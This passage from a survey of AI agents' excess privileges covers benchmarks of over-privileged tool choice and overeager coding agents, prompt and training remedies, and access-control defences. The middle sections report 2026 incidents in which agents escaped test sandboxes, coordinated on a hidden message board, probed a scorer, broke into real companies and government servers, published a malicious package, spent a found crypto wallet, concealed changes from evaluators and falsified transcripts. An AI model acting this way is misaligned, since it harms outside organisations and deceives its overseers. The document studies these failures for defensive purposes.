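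Models failed to choose the right skill in 3% to 17% of cases when the request made clear what authority was needed, but in 75% to 87% when the wording hinted at a broader job than the user needed. In the test of tool choice, the most tempting cases offered a broad tool with fewer arguments to fill in, and models failed in 75% to 98% of them. For instance, `count_in_folder` needs a folder and an account, while the more powerful `inbox_summary` needs no arguments.

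Choosing a broad skill didn't break any instruction, because the prompt required only a skill that could accomplish the task. The short description of `email-manage` also advertises that it can "organize emails in bulk with fewer parameters". Tool choice within a skill is stronger evidence, because the skill's document sets limits on what the agent may do. Models still failed in 71% to 96% of the cases where a request came close to such a limit.

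Some of these failures don't involve excessive power. Li and colleagues count any tool outside the reference answer as over-privileged, even if it is no more powerful than the right one, and they also count replies with no usable tool call as failures. This affects their conclusion that OpenAI's models became less safe as they got larger. GPT-5.4 failed more often than GPT-5.4-mini at choosing tools, but it chose tools outside the reference answer less often (43.8% compared with 58.8%). It produced no usable call in 22.8% of cases, compared with 0.5% for the smaller model. The larger model did perform worse at choosing skills.

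Some reference answers may also be too narrow. No model chose exactly the reference tools in more than 2.2% of online shopping cases, while the best model for email did so in 55%. The researchers attribute the low shopping rate to heavy overlap between the shopping tools. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 200 reference answers across all areas and initially agreed on 96.5%.

### Coding agents that do too much

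Because coding agents have a shell, their unrequested actions can have more lasting effects. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call an agent overeager when it completes a harmless request but also does something the user never authorised, such as deleting unrelated files, wiping an old credentials backup or rewriting configuration. According to a survey of the field, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), their benchmark has 500 scenarios, and they did about 7,500 runs with four agent products and six models.

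In a set of paired scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what the user had authorised, but overstepped in 17.1% of them when that statement was removed. Removing it also raised the rate by 12 to 17 percentage points for every model that could be compared across products.

Qu and colleagues conclude that a benchmark that states the limits tests whether agents can match text, not whether they can infer the limits of a task. The criticism is fair, but the result also means that users can prevent many unwanted actions by stating their limits. This seems to conflict with the finding that models ignore the limits in a skill's document. A possible explanation is that models give more weight to one short sentence in the user's request than to a restriction in a document of several hundred words.

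The survey also reports that Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which generally continue without asking, took unrequested actions much more often than OpenHands, which asks whether to continue.

*SNARE* (2026) reports a similar overall rate. In 10,000 runs with combinations of four agents and five models, 19.51% of harmless tasks led to overeager behaviour. One task was only to move a database to a new layout, but all four agents in the example exposed production credentials that they could have used through environment variables. The benchmark adapts its scenarios to bring out overeager behaviour, so this rate is not an estimate for everyday work.

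### Instructions and labels

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to use less. Zhang and colleagues compared five additions to the prompt:

| Addition to the prompt | Tools called, relative to the minimal set | Share of needed tools called |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.72 | 93% |
| Do only what the user explicitly requests | 1.42 | 89% |
| Access the minimum data necessary | 1.18 | 86% |
| First state what the user is asking for | 1.74 | 96% |
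| Ask a question if the request is ambiguous | 1.09 | 74% |
| Use only the tools on this list (the minimal set) | 0.96 | 95% |

*Averages over seven models.*

The exact list worked best, but someone has to know in advance which tools are right. When the researchers added unnecessary tools to the list, the agents made extra calls roughly in proportion. Asking a question looks like a disadvantage in the table only because the benchmark provides no replies, so an agent that asks makes no call. A real user could reply, and the agent could then continue with a more precise request.

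An agent can more easily follow an instruction to prefer weaker tools if it can tell which tools are weaker. Parkinson and colleagues added a label to every tool description in ToolPrivBench, such as "Privilege: administer, cost 9/10". They tested the labels with and without an instruction to use minimum permissions and to retry at the same privilege level after an error.

| Model | Over-privileged, nothing added | Over-privileged, labels and instruction | Completed without a powerful tool, nothing added | The same, labels only | The same, instruction only | The same, both |
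|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 16.2% | 6.4% | 5.0% | 11.0% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

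Labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools, although they cut Qwen3.5-397B's rate on the benchmark's measure from 38.4% to 19.1%. In one scenario, this model had to publish an article. With nothing added, it tried one ordinary tool, got an error and called a powerful tool. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools, got an error from each and then called the same powerful tool, but the benchmark doesn't count a powerful call made at that point. The model retried its first call only when it had both the labels and the instruction, and the retry succeeded.

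The instruction has an advantage in this benchmark because it recommends retrying, and a retry always works. If a real service stayed down for an hour, the same advice would keep an agent from using a powerful tool but wouldn't complete the task.

The labels' effect depends on what they say, not just on the extra text. When Parkinson and colleagues replaced the privilege labels with typical response times, no model improved significantly, and DeepSeek-v3.2's over-privileged rate rose from 18.6% to 30.7%. On the two small Qwen models, privilege labels kept most of their effect even when 30% of the label values were random numbers. This tolerance of errors is useful, but it also means that an agent could follow a false label from a malicious server.

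The labels in the main test were unusually good because they separated the ordinary tools from the powerful ones in every scenario. Claude Sonnet 5.5 drafted them from the tool descriptions. An independent person classified 150 of the tools as read, write or administer, and matched the labels for 82% of them.

### Self-checking and further training

Agents can also review their plans before they act. In Zhang and colleagues' SelfAudit method, the model lists the tools it intends to call, identifies the words in the request that justify each one, and removes any tools it can't justify. On the less precise requests, this reduced the average ratio for four models from 2.28 to 1.68. The share of needed tools they called also fell, from 94% to 89%.

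Most of SelfAudit's effect came from the removal step. The ratio was 1.74 when the models only had to remove unjustified tools, but rose to 2.42 when they only had to justify their choices, apparently because they kept any tool they could give a reason for. Vague requests also make it easy to find a reason. Asked for "the latest on my social media", Kimi K2.7 Code kept the tool that reads account settings because "my social media" could include them. With SelfAudit, DeepSeek-v3 called more tools than before, though it missed fewer of the ones it needed.

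Further training can change a model's behaviour more deeply, but ordinary safety training seems poorly suited to reducing over-privileged choices. Yang and colleagues trained two small models with a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful tasks. On a test of harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. For Ministral 8B, the rate of over-privileged choices fell only slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%. This is unsurprising, since the method teaches refusal of harmful tasks and the request to enrol a student is harmless.

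They then trained three small Qwen models specifically to prefer weaker tools. The models first learned from about 2,000 worked examples and then practised by reinforcement learning. Apart from small adjustments, mainly for length, the reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{task completed with ordinary tools only} \\ 0.3 & \text{not so completed, but all ordinary tools tried first} \\ -1 & \text{powerful tool called too early} \\ 0.1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

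After training, Qwen3-8B's over-privileged rate fell to 27.0%, from 64.9% in the main test, and its scores on general tests hardly changed. In the study by Parkinson and colleagues, labels and an instruction brought the same model down to 16.2% without any training. The two figures come from different set-ups, but they suggest trying labels and an instruction before training. In the training experiment, the simulated tools failed once and then never again, during both training and testing, so the models may have learned that particular pattern.

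*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports a better result for agents that run commands and use tool servers. A trained model acted safely in all 1,020 attempts at kinds of tasks it had not practised. The untrained model, given the same instruction to use the least privilege, did so in 689 (68%). The trained model came from the best of three training runs. In a routine check, that run completed 97.6% of tasks safely, while the other two completed about 86%. The tasks may also lack variety, according to the paper.

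These remedies make an unneeded call less likely, but they don't remove any access, and only a control outside the model can rule such a call out.

### What counts as needed?

To measure excess access, researchers must decide what the user authorised. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose a strict rule that counts a call as necessary only if the literal words of the request require it. Under this rule, an agent asked for an update on a user's finances needs to check the balance of only one account, and a user with most of their money in savings might find that answer useless.

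The researchers asked human raters about 340 extra calls to see how far the rule departs from what people want. The raters imagined they had made the request themselves and judged whether they would have wanted each call.

| Request | Extra calls rated | Unwanted | Neutral | Wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 30 | 93.3% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Moderately precise | 105 | 79.0% | 13.3% | 7.6% |
| Vague | 205 | 63.9% | 20.5% | 15.6% |

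Most extra calls were therefore unwelcome even after vague requests, although the strict rule counts some useful calls as faults. The raters judged lists of calls, not finished answers, so they may have underestimated how much an extra call would have improved the reply. They also had none of their own private data at stake.

Simulated tools also make these tests less like real use. In ToolPrivBench, a weaker tool that can do the job is always available. On a real system, the agent may have only a shell, or no way of knowing whether the weaker tool will be enough. The tests of skills and extra calls measure which tools the model chose, not whether the results answered the request. An agent that sees a result might decide it needs no more calls, or find a good reason to make another. The studies of coding agents come closer to real use because they run actual products and record their behavior.

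The harm from an extra call also varies. Reading a savings balance changes nothing, while deleting an old backup may be impossible to undo. A user may welcome initiative in one setting and object to it in another, and the user isn't always the only person whose permission matters. In a hospital, opening a patient's record unnecessarily could break the rules even if the patient would have appreciated a more complete answer.

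## What have agents reached that their operators did not intend?

Researchers mostly measure excess access with simulated tools, so an unnecessary call does no damage. In 2026, agents also reached real systems that their operators had never meant them to touch. Several operators published accounts detailed enough to show which tools, network routes and credentials they had supplied, which ones the agents found along the way, what the agents reached, and what somebody had wrongly assumed was closed.

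*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites a 2024 report by Buck Shlegeris about an agent with SSH access, which let it log in to a user's machine and run commands there. The agent made changes that nobody intended and left the computer unusable. It had all the access it needed from the start, much like the coding assistant that read a whole file of secrets to get one token. In the 2026 cases, by contrast, the agents found most of the important access themselves.

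### Out through a package server

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox with tools such as a command line and had no direct internet access. The agents needed software packages, so OpenAI gave them an internal server that fetched packages from outside. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities.

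From there, the agents got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident allows the route to be set out in four steps:

| Date | Access the agents used | What it opened |
|---|---|---|
| 8–9 July | The package server, through a previously unknown flaw | The public internet |
| 10 July | A public dataset on Hugging Face | 14 user credentials, with permission to write to the platform |
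| 11 July | User credentials and a flaw in Hugging Face's data processing | Credentials for Hugging Face's production systems |
| 11–13 July | Production credentials and further flaws | Code execution on 41 production workers, administrator-level access to a cluster of computers, and four private code repositories |

The agents took less than 13 hours to get from running code on one worker to administrator-level access in several clusters.

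Each result supplied what the next call needed, as with the wiki page and the database password in Maria's assistant. But someone calculating the agents' reach from what the package server was supposed to do would have listed only some software packages and missed even the first step. Agents that can discover unknown flaws can reach more than any documentation implies, and how much more is hard to predict.

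The agents also communicated with one another, which OpenAI had assumed they couldn't do. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated by sending two staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that, of the tens of thousands of agents in the test, roughly 1,200 used a message board that one of them had set up on the package server. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

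The agents needed no stolen credential for the message board, because an agent that could install packages could also leave text where the others would see it. One agent found the 14 user credentials and posted them on the board, where any agent that read them could use them.

In May, agents left notes for one another on the package server, and an internal OpenAI team noticed some of that activity. On 26 June, agents combined a credential shared by many workloads with another flaw to gain administrator access to the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. After the server failed on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had a new message board and had regained internet access.

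Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes such events as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The repairs removed one credential and fixed one flaw, but the package server still connected the agents to one another and, indirectly, to the internet.

The agents apparently attacked Hugging Face only to get better scores on their test. OpenAI concludes that they were looking for solutions, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents had tasks that may be impossible. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and these unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board.

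According to METR, the agents worked out within hours how to generate the secret text that proves success. They held back because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. As far as METR knows, OpenAI never built that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without contacting Hugging Face.

Training may have encouraged this behaviour. OpenAI found that the more heavily involved of the two models, a research prototype, had probed systems outside its tasks increasingly often during one training run. When an attempt succeeded, the model received the same reward as for an honest solution.

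The agents also used the systems of companies that had no part in the test. One agent ran code in a sandbox hosted by the cloud company Modal. Modal's chief technology officer said a customer had published an address where anyone could run code without logging in, in a statement quoted by the programmer and AI writer Simon Willison (2026).

OpenAI has corrected its account since July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the company had called the research prototype a pre-release model, but in August OpenAI said it had never intended to release the prototype. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI also later disclosed limited use of four accounts on outside services.

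### Internet access by mistake and by design

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs for signs of internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Their task was to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden text, and the prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, its partner in running the tests, so the models didn't need to break out of the test environment to reach the internet.

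Nobody had given them access to the three organisations, so they found or created their own:

- Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, whose name matched a real company's web domain. In four runs, it attacked the real company instead, extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 opened an account on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 systems, including a security company's scanner. Claude obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.
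- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, partly by using credentials from an exposed debugging page.

Mythos 5 registered its PyPI account itself, so a review of the credentials it was given would not have covered that account. An agent on the open internet can sign up for many services this way and post things that other people, or their software, will read. Some websites are open enough for this to happen on a large scale. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years.

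Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had false information about their surroundings. That explains why the attacks began, but not why some continued. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the company was real, but that never made it stop. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

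Only the research model, the newest of the three, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic sees this as consistent with newer models behaving better but concedes that three isolated incidents are weak evidence.

In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made 122 test runs in which it deliberately connected agents to the internet. It found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, across 10 of the runs. All the attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm, according to the technical report that Willison quotes.

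Seventeen of the 19 actions involved an Anthropic model, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions*. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* identifies the model as Mythos 5 and attributes a couple of actions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that AISI had disabled some of the models' cybersecurity safeguards and hadn't explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. Anthropic thinks its own incidents would probably not have happened if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. The earlier result that Claude Code overstepped less when the user stated what was authorised supports this view. But the Hugging Face incident shows that knowing the scope is not always enough, because METR found agents that recognised the attack as out of scope and joined it anyway.

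### Research questions that led into government systems

Agents have also broken into systems without being told to. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*, in June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent had to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. OpenAI expected it to use published statistics.

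Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November. Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to the statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to make the server carry out the agent's instructions without an account or password.

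The agent read parts of the server's internal program files and settings, got a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials.

This time, the outer boundary that failed belonged to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Its website was supposed to let the public view statistics without giving them control over the server. OpenAI could not have found this weakness by reviewing its own tools and credentials. An operator who describes an agent's access as "reads public web pages" leaves out how those websites will respond to unexpected requests.

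In other cases, agents found credentials in public. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents found an exposed access key for a Victorian health reporting system and retrieved configuration details and aggregate survey results. *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, an article on the Romanian news site Financiarul that cites Fortune, reports that a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found somebody's cryptocurrency wallet on 26 June and used it to buy something its task required. In its written reasoning, the model considered whether it had permission and decided that it could use the information because it had found it in public, and that someone would probably steal the money anyway.

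Such a wallet, like the keys on a developer's machine, works for anyone who holds it, so the agent's own judgement was the only remaining check on the purchase.

Financiarul also reports that an agent searching for public information got into an organisation's internal system, changed it and downloaded 147,451 rows from non-public tables. It did not tell the evaluators what it had done. Another agent took 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website after the site initially blocked its request.

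### The cases side by side

| Case | What the operator supplied | What the agents found or made | What they reached | What somebody assumed was closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | A command line and a package server | Software flaws, user credentials and production credentials | Production systems and private code | The route from the package server to the internet, and communication between agents |
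| Claude Opus 4.7 | A machine that was online by mistake | Weaknesses in a real company's systems, then its credentials | Several hundred rows of production data | The internet |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A machine that was online by mistake | A registry account, then a security company's credentials | 15 systems, and more of the security company's infrastructure | The internet |
| Anthropic's research model | A machine that was online by mistake | Credentials on an exposed page | One company's application | The internet |
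| AISI | Internet access, on purpose | Real people and organisations to target | Nothing, because the attempts failed | No network route |
| Medicare | Web access for a research task | A flaw in a public server | Internal files and settings | The server behind the public website |

The supplied access in every row includes a network route but no credential for any of the systems the agents eventually entered. A reviewer who checked only the supplied credentials would therefore have missed the danger in all of these cases. As noted earlier, a coding agent without network access could not use a cloud key. The agents in these cases had network access and found keys in public datasets, on debugging pages and on servers they had already broken into, except in the Medicare case, where the agent didn't need one.

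The operators had also assumed, without checking, that some routes were closed. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until Anthropic's review in July, although the earliest incident dates from April. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully checking every internet path before the tests, or monitoring the logs live, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

The affected organisations often noticed nothing, though Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and, according to Axios, reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events before it knew whose agents were responsible. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had detected the activity. Services Australia learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI, which had documented the incident internally by 12 August and emailed the agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to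 an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff saw it the next day.

### How common are such incidents?

These cases don't show how often agents do this in ordinary use. Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122, or 8%. The figures aren't directly comparable, because AISI included failed attempts and deliberately gave every run internet access, which Anthropic's runs were not supposed to have.

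OpenAI's retrospective review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", Information Age reports. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by 26 September the company had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned agent activity. A notification doesn't necessarily mean that an agent broke in. For agents in everyday use, there is no comparable count of the runs in which nothing went wrong.

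Tests may also make such behaviour more likely. Several of these agents had orders to attack something, and their operators had removed safeguards that customers' agents normally have. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production host program and system prompt could make a model more than a hundred times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents. Both companies are making claims about their own products. The Medicare agent behaved this way without orders to attack, but it too was an internal agent without the usual safeguards.

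Most of the evidence comes from the companies that ran the agents, and outsiders could check only part of it. METR took no payment for its investigation apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's report. METR read OpenAI's report only after it was published and did not set out to confirm its claims. Because there were so many long transcripts, METR delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable.

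The records may contain errors. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, for instance by making it look as if they had run a different command. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different copies of the records, but readers outside OpenAI can't verify that.

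Collections of incidents are also biased by who publishes. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public sources, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards. That share is probably due more to how much Anthropic discloses than to how its models compare with others.

OpenAI issued its first reports under a new disclosure framework in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Its list later grew to 19 incidents, according to Financiarul. Most of them happened in May or June, but OpenAI identified or published them months later. A low count for recent months could therefore just mean that nobody has found those incidents yet.

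## How can an agent's reach be limited without losing the task?

An operator can limit which tools an agent gets, which arguments those tools accept, what the credentials behind them allow, which files and network connections the agent's code can use, and which data may pass between tools. The operator can also require a person to approve a call before it runs. Any of these limits can block a call that the task needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore argues that developers should judge a limit by its false denials, delays and burden on users as well as by the attacks it prevents. The field has no agreed criteria for judging limits this way.

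Suppose Jonas works in a finance department and has an assistant for his mail and files. Four of its tools are sources, which return data: `read_mail`, `read_file`, `fetch_page` and `run_command`, which runs shell commands on his laptop. Four are sinks, which can send data out: `send_mail`, `share_file` (which creates a public link to a file), and again `fetch_page` and `run_command`. Data can take 4 × 4 = 16 routes from a source to a sink. Jonas types, "Anna has mailed me a question about the March sales. Please work out the total and reply to her."

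### Offering fewer tools

This task needs no web pages or public links. If the host program withholds `fetch_page` and `share_file`, three sources and two sinks remain, and the number of routes falls from 16 to six. The host program also has to refuse calls to the withheld tools, because hiding a tool's definition doesn't block calls to it.

Risk-aware causal gating, the method that *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* proposes, chooses the tools again before every step. Each tool has a risk level and a list of the facts it needs and produces. A medium- or high-risk tool may also need authorization facts, which only a trusted step can establish. The method works out the cheapest chain of calls that leads to the goal and finds the tools that could come next, $F_t$. Of these, the agent gets

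$$V_t = \{\, i \in F_t : \text{risk}_i = \text{low} \;\text{ or }\; \alpha_i \subseteq s_t \,\}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the set of authorization facts that tool $i$ needs and $s_t$ is the set of facts established so far.

In Jonas's case, `send_mail` might require the fact `recipient_confirmed`. The agent doesn't have `send_mail` while it reads Anna's message, so a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox can't succeed at that point. The tool becomes available once a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. Jonas may not have to do this himself, because in the paper's benchmark the tool that reads an email can also establish the fact from the message's verified metadata.

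The method scores each chain of calls by adding the number of calls to $\lambda$ times the total risk penalty, which is 1 for a medium-risk call and 4 for a high-risk one, and picks the chain with the lowest score. Suppose an agent could finish a task with one high-risk call or five low-risk ones, which score 5. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the high-risk call scores 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the method picks it. If no trusted step can authorise that call, the agent gets no usable tool and the task fails. With $\lambda = 2$, the high-risk call scores 9, so the method picks the five low-risk calls.

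The benchmark has 182 synthetic tasks and 100 tools. In the main test, a simple program played an agent that obeys any planted instruction it has the tool for. Every attack succeeded when the agent had all the tools. With gating at $\lambda = 2$, no attack succeeded and the agent still completed every task. At $\lambda = 0.5$, it completed only 89% of them. Seven real language models never called the targeted tool under gating, but they called it in 25% of attempts under a similar filter that ignored risk.

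This result follows almost directly from the design, since an agent can't call a tool it doesn't have. Deciding which facts to trust is harder. When the attacker's text could forge an authorization fact, the attack success rate returned to 25%. Gating also doesn't check the arguments an agent passes to a tool once that tool is released. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found a similar gap in the agent frameworks it audited, which let developers choose an agent's tools but don't authorize each call by default.

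### Limiting the arguments

A rule on a tool call's arguments could allow `send_mail` only if the recipient is Anna. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks every call against a list of such rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An ordinary program then checks whether each change would narrow or expand what the agent can do. Changes that narrow it take effect automatically, while those that expand it need approval.

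Their example is a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

1. At first, the agent may only search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes rules for reading mail and posting to Slack. This is an expansion, so it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The new rule allows messages only to that name, which is a narrowing.
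4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows `send_email`, so the program blocks the call. Adding a rule for it would be another expansion.

Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection in office, banking and travel tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark. On both, agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. A simpler defence, in which a model picks a set of whole tools at the start, blocked fewer attacks, and agents using it completed fewer ordinary tasks. This defence has to allow or forbid `send_email` entirely, while a rule on arguments can allow it for one recipient.

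These tests used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. In the same study, AgentDojo attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded only 6.8% of the time without any defence and 0.5% with Progent, so Progent probably prevents fewer attacks on current models.

The main tests also accepted every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user, so the approval step did not contribute to the low attack rates. Those came mostly from the model that wrote the rules. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the changes were expansions, so a reviewer would have had few to read.

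*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a stricter design for coding agents. The host program sets an upper limit on the agent's authority before the agent reads any project file or tool result, so outside text can't influence the limit. Helper agents can receive only part of that authority. The drawback is that the limit has to cover the whole task in advance. An agent with Alice's to-do list would need permission to use Slack before anyone had read the list and seen that it mentions Slack.

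With a recipient rule, Jonas's assistant still has six routes, but the three that end in `send_mail` now lead only to Anna. The rule doesn't restrict the body of the message, which could contain anything the agent has read. It also doesn't restrict `run_command`. If the token for Jonas's mailbox is in the laptop's environment, the agent can use it in a command to send mail to anyone.

### Keeping credentials away from the agent

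A credential broker holds the key to a service outside the agent, so neither the model nor its shell commands ever receive it. When the agent requests a call, the broker checks the request, attaches the key and forwards the request to the service.

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, built a broker of this kind and tested it with ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. It starts with no permissions. For each request, the agent submits a plan, and MiniScope calculates the smallest set of OAuth scopes that covers every call in it. In simplified form, if $x_g$ is 1 when the user grants scope $g$ and 0 otherwise, MiniScope solves

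$$\min \sum_g w_g x_g \quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_{g \,:\, t \in g} x_g \ge 1 \;\text{ for every tool } t \text{ in the plan}$$

The weight $w_g$ is larger for scopes that allow more tools. MiniScope then asks the user for any permission that is still missing.

Calculating the smallest set of permissions worked better than asking a language model for it. Proprietary models reached 70% to 83% optimality, and open models 20% to 34%. The calculation also showed that six existing connectors had more permissions than they needed. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* observes that MiniScope's designers do not discuss whether the smallest set is unique. Two sets could have the same weight, with one exposing a user's mail and the other their files.

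MiniScope added 1% to 7% to the running time, but its interruptions are a bigger drawback. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it prompted the user for confirmation 18% to 60% of the time, depending on the type of user. It also gives no protection within a scope the user has granted, so an agent with permission to send mail could send the wrong mail.

A broker stops an agent from copying or leaking a key, but the agent can still misuse any access the broker offers. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan argues that this access should change with each task, because companies usually give an agent every credential its role might need. He proposes a fixed upper limit for each role, a classifier that narrows it for the current task, and a ban on certain combinations of access.

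The broker should also withdraw access after use. *CreepScope* points out that authorising each call correctly is different from keeping privileges low over a credential's whole lifetime. A short-lived token removes access automatically, but if it expires during a long task, the agent has to stop or get a new one.

With the mail token in a broker, the shell can no longer send mail as Jonas. The assistant still has six routes, because a shell command can upload a file to a public website without a credential.

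### Restricting files and the network

A sandbox limits what a program can access, whatever command the model writes. Jonas's employer could run `run_command` in a sandbox that can read the finance folder but has no network connection, and then delete anything the command wrote. The shell would no longer be a sink, and the three remaining routes would all end in a message to Anna.

Local tool servers need similar limits. In *MCP-SandboxScan*, Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe a sandbox that passes a server only selected environment variables, gives it access to one folder, and denies or mediates network access by default. Many existing servers can't run in it unchanged, so the researchers recommend an operating-system-level sandbox for those.

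A sandbox doesn't control what a program does with the data it is allowed to read. When Tan and colleagues planted recognisable values in environment variables, files and arguments, 12 of 33 servers returned some of those values in text that a model would read. A sandbox around the shell also doesn't restrict `send_mail`, which runs outside it.

Sandboxes can also stop useful work. A coding agent without network access can't install a package or look up an error message. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's sandbox is safe but takes a lot of maintenance, because each new capability must be configured and anything that requires the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Operators often compromise by allowing access to a few network addresses. They then rely on the agent being unable to reach the rest of the internet through those services,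 as OpenAI did with its package server before the attack on Hugging Face.

### Following the data with ChainCaps

The finance folder also contains a file of salaries. None of the limits so far would stop the agent from reading that file and including the salaries in its reply to Anna, because it is allowed to read the folder and to email Anna.

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, call this permission laundering: restricted data reaches a forbidden destination through a series of permitted calls. In their example, an agent reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises both, and emails the summary to a distribution list. ChainCaps is a program that sits between the agent and its MCP servers and handles the example as follows:

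1. **Each value gets a list of permitted destinations when it enters.** The salaries may only appear on the user's screen. The public figures may also go to outside addresses.
2. **A combined value keeps only the destinations that all its sources share.** The summary may therefore appear on the screen but not leave the company.
3. **Text in the model's context restricts everything the model writes afterwards.** ChainCaps can't tell which earlier text influenced a new argument, so it assumes that all of it did.
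4. **ChainCaps checks the destination before data goes out.** It blocks the email and allows the summary on the screen.
5. **An exception covers one exact request.** ChainCaps accepts a signed, single-use token tied to the destination and to the data's origins, so nobody can reuse it for another message.

If tool $t$ turns the values $x_1, \dots, x_k$ into $y$, and $B(x)$ is the set of destinations still open to $x$, then

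$$B(y) = \text{Pass}(t) \cap B(x_1) \cap \dots \cap B(x_k)$$

where $\text{Pass}(t)$ is the widest set that the tool's output may have. An intersection can't add anything, so without an exception no chain of calls can give data a destination that its sources lacked.

Jiang and colleagues tested five models on 82 tasks, 56 with attacks and 26 ordinary ones, with three runs for each condition:

| Model | Successful attacks without ChainCaps | Successful attacks with ChainCaps | Ordinary tasks completed with ChainCaps |
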